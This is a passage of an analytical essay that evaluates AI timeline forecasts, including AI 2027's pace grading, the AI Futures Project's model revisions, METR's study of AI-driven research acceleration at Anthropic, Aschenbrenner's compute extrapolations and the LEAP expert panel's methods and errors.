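The takeoff then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give quite different dates:

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

So the choice of average alone moves the start by almost a year and the end by almost a year and a half.

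The AI Futures Project did not rely on the 65% result alone, because it expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, which would make later progress slower than the division assumes. With a correction from its own model, the projected takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

A more basic problem is that the team takes a multiplier from the part of the scenario that extended existing trends and applies it to the part that depends on AI speeding up AI research. That feedback loop won't necessarily run at 65% speed just because the earlier trends did. Takeoff could take several times as long if AI helps researchers less than the scenario assumed, or could still be fast after a late start if AI helps them more.

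In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of its pace. They calculated that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, meaning that an AI company would then rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo added that a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

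Part of the rise from 65% to 75% comes from changes in method rather than faster progress. The team dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been much slower than predicted, and began to estimate uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public.

### What did not stretch

The AI Futures Project found most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 about right. As the story predicted, AI agents for ordinary errands struggled to find users, and coding agents began to change programmers' work. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the team estimated that the real lead among American companies was two months or less.

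In August the AI Futures Project thought AI 2027's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In that section the Chinese government pools the country's AI research, and the team saw no sign that this had happened. The technical details about China were fine. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story, and 12% still seemed a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's computing power.

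*AI 2027* made its largest numerical error in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey the team chose to track this showed no progress. The team suspects that it picked a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, but forecasters often explain misses this way. The pace method can't give a date for this prediction, because it divides by the pace of progress, which here is zero. The technology in the scenario can arrive at three-quarters of the predicted speed, but stretching the timeline won't predict when voters or the Chinese government will act. Revenue, the social measure closest to the product, has kept up with the forecast much better.

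### Later during 2025, earlier during 2026

The same forecasters also publish timelines that do not depend on the scenario, and these moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, replaced the scenario's separate models with a single one covering everything from coding to superintelligence. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

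Then the dates moved earlier again. These are the medians for the automated coder only:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was also earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release.

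Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or around six months at four months per doubling. His new opinion about the required time horizon therefore accounts for roughly a third of his revision.

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, so Lifland and colleagues added two other methods in the August update. One tracks revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters then have to guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. The other, which they prefer, tracks coding uplift.

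An uplift of 1 means that AI gives programmers no help, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus one. If U0 is today's uplift and d is the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, then after time t

U(t) = 1 + (U0 − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimates imply an automated coder in May 2028.

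The forecast date moves by two and a half years depending on which available measurement of AI's help to programmers it starts from. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey published in April, Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting at 4 gives September 2027.

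The doubling time rests on similarly weak evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Lifland and colleagues suspected that staff overestimate their own speed-up and argued that a constant bias would still leave a fast trend. That is true, but it does not account for the changes in respondents and averaging method between the surveys.

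Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates from time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs for all three himself. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

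### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed computing, staffing and survey data, as well as performance data for released and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main result uses an index that combines scores from many tests. From October 2025 the index rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier rate of about 15. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives METR's 95% interval for this ratio as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more when the acceleration began.

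Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, adding roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because a company's progress also depends on things AI does not increase as easily, such as computing power for experiments.

METR's estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration is sensitive to its assumptions and data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests are, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Many of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much research.

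Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic exercised its right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR nonetheless saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

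Anthropic's safety policy has its own milestone for this, "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. People can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached even when its criteria are written down.

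### Keeping the runs that fit

METR's estimate was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

The team's model forecasts by simulating thousands of futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments. As part of its response, the team kept only the runs in which AI-driven acceleration had reached 1.7 by November 2026. Fewer than forty in a thousand of Kokotajlo's runs would meet that condition. In the runs that met it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

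Filtering is a legitimate way to update on evidence if at least some of the runs resemble the real world, but it can go badly wrong if none do. Suppose a driver has a simulation in which traffic is either light or heavy for the whole trip. She expects the trip to take an hour, but after ten minutes she is already halfway. Only the runs with very light traffic match, so the filtered forecast is that she will arrive in ten more minutes. If the first half was motorway and the second half is city streets, she will arrive much later than that, and filtering can't correct the forecast because no run included a change of road.

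The team knew that something was wrong with the model. It looked for explanations but could not reach strong conclusions. When it also required the surviving runs to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. It then compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
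| Straight-line improvement in AI's choice of experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The spread is about a year and a half, and most of these methods depend on data from one company. All the authors still concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

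### Learning or instability

A forecaster who never changes a date is not paying attention, so revisions are no disgrace. But there is a limit to how often large ones should happen. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to end up at each:

p today = Σ P(evidence) × p after that evidence

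Someone who gives an event a 10% chance today should therefore see at most a one-in-six chance of ever raising that estimate to 60%, because a sixth of 60% is already 10%. If she often makes such jumps, her earlier probabilities were too confident. The rule also means that nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next revision.

The AI Futures Project passes the second test. Its dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so there was no steady drift from which a reader could have predicted the next revision. On the first test, an outcome with a modelled probability below 4% counts against the project, but not decisively, because a group that tracks many indicators will see a few outcomes that unlikely.

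The particular surprise is more worrying because it concerns how much AI helps before coding is fully automated, a single quantity that the team could only estimate from staff surveys and indirect measures. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later largely because the team expected less of this help. Less than a year later, METR reported more of it than almost any run of that model allowed, and the forecasts moved earlier again. New information drove both changes, but neither estimate was solid enough to justify a shift of years.

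Medians also exaggerate the swings in the forecasts. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would by October 2070. When the range is this wide, modest changes in the odds for the next few years can move the median a long way. A government official who read only the August median, January 2030, would have had to redo their plans in November, even though the full range had already given them a reason to prepare for 2027.

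Evidence to judge at least the most extreme of these dates should come soon, but it may be less clear than one would hope. METR has found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### The slowdown that the forecast leaves out

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not decided whether to forecast when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. The supplementary material implied that the forecasts were of actual arrival dates, but some of the forecasters had been assuming no slowdown. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast excludes any "substantial deliberate slowdown".

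Anthropic provided a test of that condition within three weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). The company delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

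Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. They can both be right, because Amodei was judging how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland was estimating how much it changes the date of a milestone. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed training run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

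Other restrictions do more. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Here are Lifland's estimates, with one from his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, for a limit on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable:

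| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

The delays get longer as takeoff proceeds, because each generation of AI arrives late to help build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

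On these estimates, Anthropic's delay does not come close to triggering the exception in the November forecast. But nobody has said how large a slowdown has to be to count as "substantial". If several companies adopted waiting periods in 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher then arrived in March 2028, Lifland and colleagues could reasonably say that the forecast's condition had not been met, and a critic could just as reasonably say that the forecast was wrong. Specifying a threshold in months beforehand would prevent this dispute.

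The forecasters also want the condition to fail. They think companies should pause before building such a system, and they published in a hurry in the hope that the forecast would be self-defeating. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to do the work safely. Anyone using the forecast to think about society in 2028 still needs an estimate of how likely such a slowdown is, which is a political question separate from when the technology could arrive.

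### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, reached his 2027 forecast by a simpler method than the AI Futures Project used. He counted orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in what he called effective compute. This is the physical computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms, so he could add the orders of magnitude from each.

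In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. Effective compute, which combines the two, had grown by roughly 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He compared AI's progress over that period to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five. He argued that a second jump of the same size could take AI from the high-school level to doing the work of an AI researcher, which made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

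Situational Awareness added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", for changes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it use a computer or think for longer before answering. It did not count these changes in orders of magnitude, though they matter a great deal to whether a chatbot can work as a colleague.

The date Situational Awareness gives for AGI is imprecise even on its own figures. It forecasts growth of three to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand to a million. If AGI requires five, reaching it would take a little over three years at the fast end of that range and almost seven at the slow end.

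The more serious weakness is the step from computing power to ability. No one has a scale on which a preschooler, a high-school student and an AI researcher are equal distances apart, and a high-school student who reads much more does not automatically become a researcher. Aschenbrenner drew a straight line through a trend he could measure, then labelled its points by analogy. METR's time horizons at least replace the analogy with a measurement, which is one reason later forecasters preferred them.

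Training compute seems to have grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner projected. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year before. On Aschenbrenner's trend, the largest run should have roughly tripled in that time. The estimate is very uncertain because companies keep such figures secret. AI still improved quickly over that year, so if the estimate is right, more of the progress came from better algorithms and from what he called unhobbling than his count would suggest.

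### Aschenbrenner's other dates

*Situational Awareness* also gives dates for financial and political milestones. Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months. Extending that trend, he suggested that a big technology company might have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026.

That claim is hard to settle because companies such as Google and Microsoft put AI into products they already sold. OpenAI's revenue fell behind Aschenbrenner's extrapolation, in which a rate of $10 billion a year in early 2025, doubling every six months, would have reached $40 billion in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's 2025 grading gave a figure of about $20 billion for OpenAI, slightly more than *AI 2027* had predicted.

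Anthropic grew faster, with annualised revenue that had been rising tenfold each year and had reached the $10 billion range by April 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion would take a year at that rate, or 14 to 17 months at the five- to sevenfold annual growth the forecasters assumed in August. Aschenbrenner's revenue date was therefore probably too early, but by months rather than many years.

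Situational Awareness was less accurate about open models, which anyone can download and run. It predicted that open models would find it much harder to compete as companies stopped publishing their best ideas. Yet in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that reasoned at length before answering, only four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. In August 2026, Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models, were still only about seven months behind the American leaders. Secrecy may have kept the gap from closing, but the gap did not become as wide as Situational Awareness predicted.

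Aschenbrenner's boldest political forecast in Situational Awareness was that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence and that officials would step in once they understood what was coming. That date has not passed. By the end of November 2026, the White House had agreed with China on an incident hotline and issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated steps similar to Anthropic's decision to place outside evaluators inside the company. Amodei was asking for laws on testing and speed limits, under which private companies would keep building the technology with supervision. AGI could still arrive in 2027, as Aschenbrenner thought plausible, and belong to a company that the government inspects but does not run.

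## Expert panels that put numbers on 2030: LEAP and its predecessors

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner made their forecasts alone or with a few colleagues, so a change in one person's opinion could move a date by a year or more. Surveys depend less on any one person because they pool hundreds or thousands of answers. The most ambitious current survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month since June 2025, it has asked experts to forecast numbers such as the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030.

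These panels have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Their forecasts of how people use AI have a shorter and more mixed record.

### Thousands of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated almost all the earlier questions, so the rounds are easy to compare. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model. AI agents that can finish a day's worth of software work have probably done both already.

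In this survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was also 69 years earlier than the median for full automation of labour (2047 versus 2116). Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because the second question was about when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do them, whether or not employers let them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The two medians are hard to reconcile, and nothing in the survey shows which one better reflects what researchers believe. Perhaps respondents thought of something short and self-contained when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation".

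The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all five kinds of expert it covered had shortened their estimates in recent years. That is a bad sign for the forecasts' reliability, because the direction of sound revisions should be unpredictable.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, runs LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, and some 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some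 questions so it can track how individuals' forecasts change.

Most questions ask panellists to forecast a quantity on a given date, and include resolution criteria and a recent value for reference. Panellists give a central forecast, usually with a range, and explain their reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. As in the Delphi method, panellists answer separately and can later see what the others said, but LEAP does not push them towards agreement.

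LEAP ties part of the payment to accuracy through a proper scoring rule, one under which forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score. Someone who gives an event probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If they privately think the probability is q, their expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.21. If the same forecaster exaggerates to 60%, the expected penalty rises to 0.30.

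Recruitment is a weaker point. LEAP's lists held about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them (7%) had completed a survey. Among those in industry, 57 of 1,640 had. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to make the participants resemble everyone on the lists, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can only correct for traits the researchers can observe, such as a person's field, so it would not remove the bias if people with strong views about AI were keener to join.

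### The first medians for 2030

These are some of the median expert's forecasts from the summer and early autumn of 2025:

| Measure | Starting value | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% |
| Adults using AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% |
| Global private investment in AI, per year | $130 billion | $260 billion |

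Most of these numbers describe how people will use AI, so they address social effects directly, without needing a date for AGI. But they don't show how each panellist reached the number. Two people could both say 18% of work hours, one expecting powerful AI that spreads slowly and the other expecting mediocre AI that spreads fast.

LEAP also gave panellists a misleading starting value for the share of work hours assisted by AI. The value was 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Someone who expected ninefold growth would have answered 18% from the first figure and 37% from the second.

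Experts disagreed a good deal. Their median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation into two parts:

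total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance between their central forecasts

Across all questions, the first part made up 49% of the variance and the second 51%. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so a typical expert's own range is only about 70% as wide as the panel's. An official who consults a single expert will therefore see too narrow a range, even after taking that expert's uncertainty into account. Choosing an expert from a different profession wouldn't help much, because the four groups gave similar forecasts.

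Where the panel did differ clearly was from the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

To compare the panel with those company leaders, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. LEAP then asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

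On average, the experts predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote can be 90% sure that she will win.

Let p be a panellist's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it even if it didn't. The expected share is

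s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal worked through it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In an example with figures adapted from that post, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to think it has happened if it hasn't. Because LEAP scores her by squared error, her answer should be 36%, the average of those two shares weighted by their probabilities. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%.

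Running the formula backwards shows how little an answer of 23% reveals:

| Choose "rapid" if it happens | Choose "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Nobody can do this conversion for the real panel, because LEAP did not ask for a and b. It is also unclear which question panellists thought they were answering. The scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and the superforecaster David Mathers admitted that he had misread it. If the report itself presents a share as a probability, many panellists probably confused the two as well.

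The institute corrected the wording but defended the question. It wanted something it could score, and it needed a judge because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who leads the project, also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings. That is fair, since this was one of 18 questions, but it was the one closest to what most readers wanted to know. titotal suggests asking panellists directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that can be scored, which would have taken them a few more minutes.

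The old version was still circulating in December 2025, when Wladawsky-Berger (2025) told blog readers that experts saw only a 23% chance. Aigazine, a news site, also called it "23% odds". Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, made a similar complaint about a later LEAP survey. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post left out nuance that was in the full report.

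People also disagreed about the scenarios themselves. Bouchard thought that even the slow scenario, in which robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, assumed too much progress. A few panellists thought the world had already reached that scenario.

### What changed by the spring of 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. The question asks what level AI will reach by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most individuals moved by less than one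 level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

The wave also included a question about AGI, though there were no 2025 answers to compare with. LEAP defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would fall before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would fall after 2065.

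The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in the late 2050s. This is approximate because medians from a group don't combine exactly, but leaving out the condition makes it seem that the experts expected AGI several years sooner than they did.

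The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are odder. In April the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. But the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so progress after December would have to slow to one doubling in more than two years. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown.

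There could be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power. People may also be more willing to extend a trend over eight months than over four years. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, just short of the forecast for December.

### Harms and benefits under slow and rapid progress

The next two waves asked what would follow if AI progress up to 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid. These are conditional forecasts of the kind needed for the step from a technology to a society. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the harms and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* the benefits. The median expert's answers include:

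| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

The experts did not expect quick benefits even if AI progressed rapidly. Many wrote that people die of malaria or tuberculosis more because of poverty and weak health systems than because of a lack of treatments. They also expected life satisfaction around the world to stay at about 5.5 on a scale of 0 to 10 in every scenario. If they are right, knowing when powerful AI arrives would help a good deal in predicting life expectancy in 2100 but very little in predicting how content people are in 2040.

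Subtracting one column from the other doesn't isolate the effect of AI. A world with rapid progress is probably also one in which governments chose not to restrain AI and investors kept funding it, and those choices could affect crime or health on their own.

The risk forecasts also offer a rough check on the disputed 23%. The unconditional forecasts of an AI catastrophe were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If only the slow and rapid scenarios existed, and w were the weight on the rapid one, then for 2030

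0.3% = w × 1% + (1 − w) × 0.08%

and w is about 24%. The 2050 figures give 25%. This is only suggestive, because it ignores the moderate scenario, which would probably lower the weight, and treats medians as if they were averages. Still, it gives some reason to think the misreported number wasn't wildly different from what the experts believed.

For smaller disasters, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public said 35%.

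The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count under the resolution criteria because Anthropic had already released the models, although anyone who had forecast that governments would soon start blocking access to powerful AI was right in substance.

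### Benchmarks and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute had seen experts underestimate AI before. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists and superforecasters together to forecast disasters and try to change each other's minds. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute reported that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while experts put it at 6%. Those forecasts won't resolve for decades, but participants also forecast progress on three AI benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). Progress was faster than either group expected.

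LEAP's coding forecast failed much faster. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The exact score is therefore unreliable, but a forecast for 2030 should not be in doubt after a few weeks.

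On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd is on the panel and had been more bullish than most, but his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was also far too low. He blames this on expecting the faster trend since 2024 to fall partway back to the old one, and on thinking in percentage points. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points a year will soon be far behind.

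The most dramatic case is the Millennium Prize forecast, which LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

A 60% forecast of something that then happens is not wrong in itself. The timing is what counts against the panel. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 means

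1 − 0.4^(1/15.3) ≈ 6% a year

The solution came about a year after the survey. Most experts presumably thought the chance would grow as AI improved, so they would have given that first year less than 6%. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was around 2054.

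This evidence may exaggerate how much experts underestimate AI progress, because underestimates show up sooner. A forecast for 2030 proves too low as soon as AI passes it, but it usually can't prove too high until 2030. So in 2026, nearly all the long-range forecasts that have already failed will be underestimates, even if the panel's errors eventually balance out.

Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed don't have this problem. A survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025 is the best set available. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median answers of its 421 participants with the results at the end of the year:

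| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
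| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

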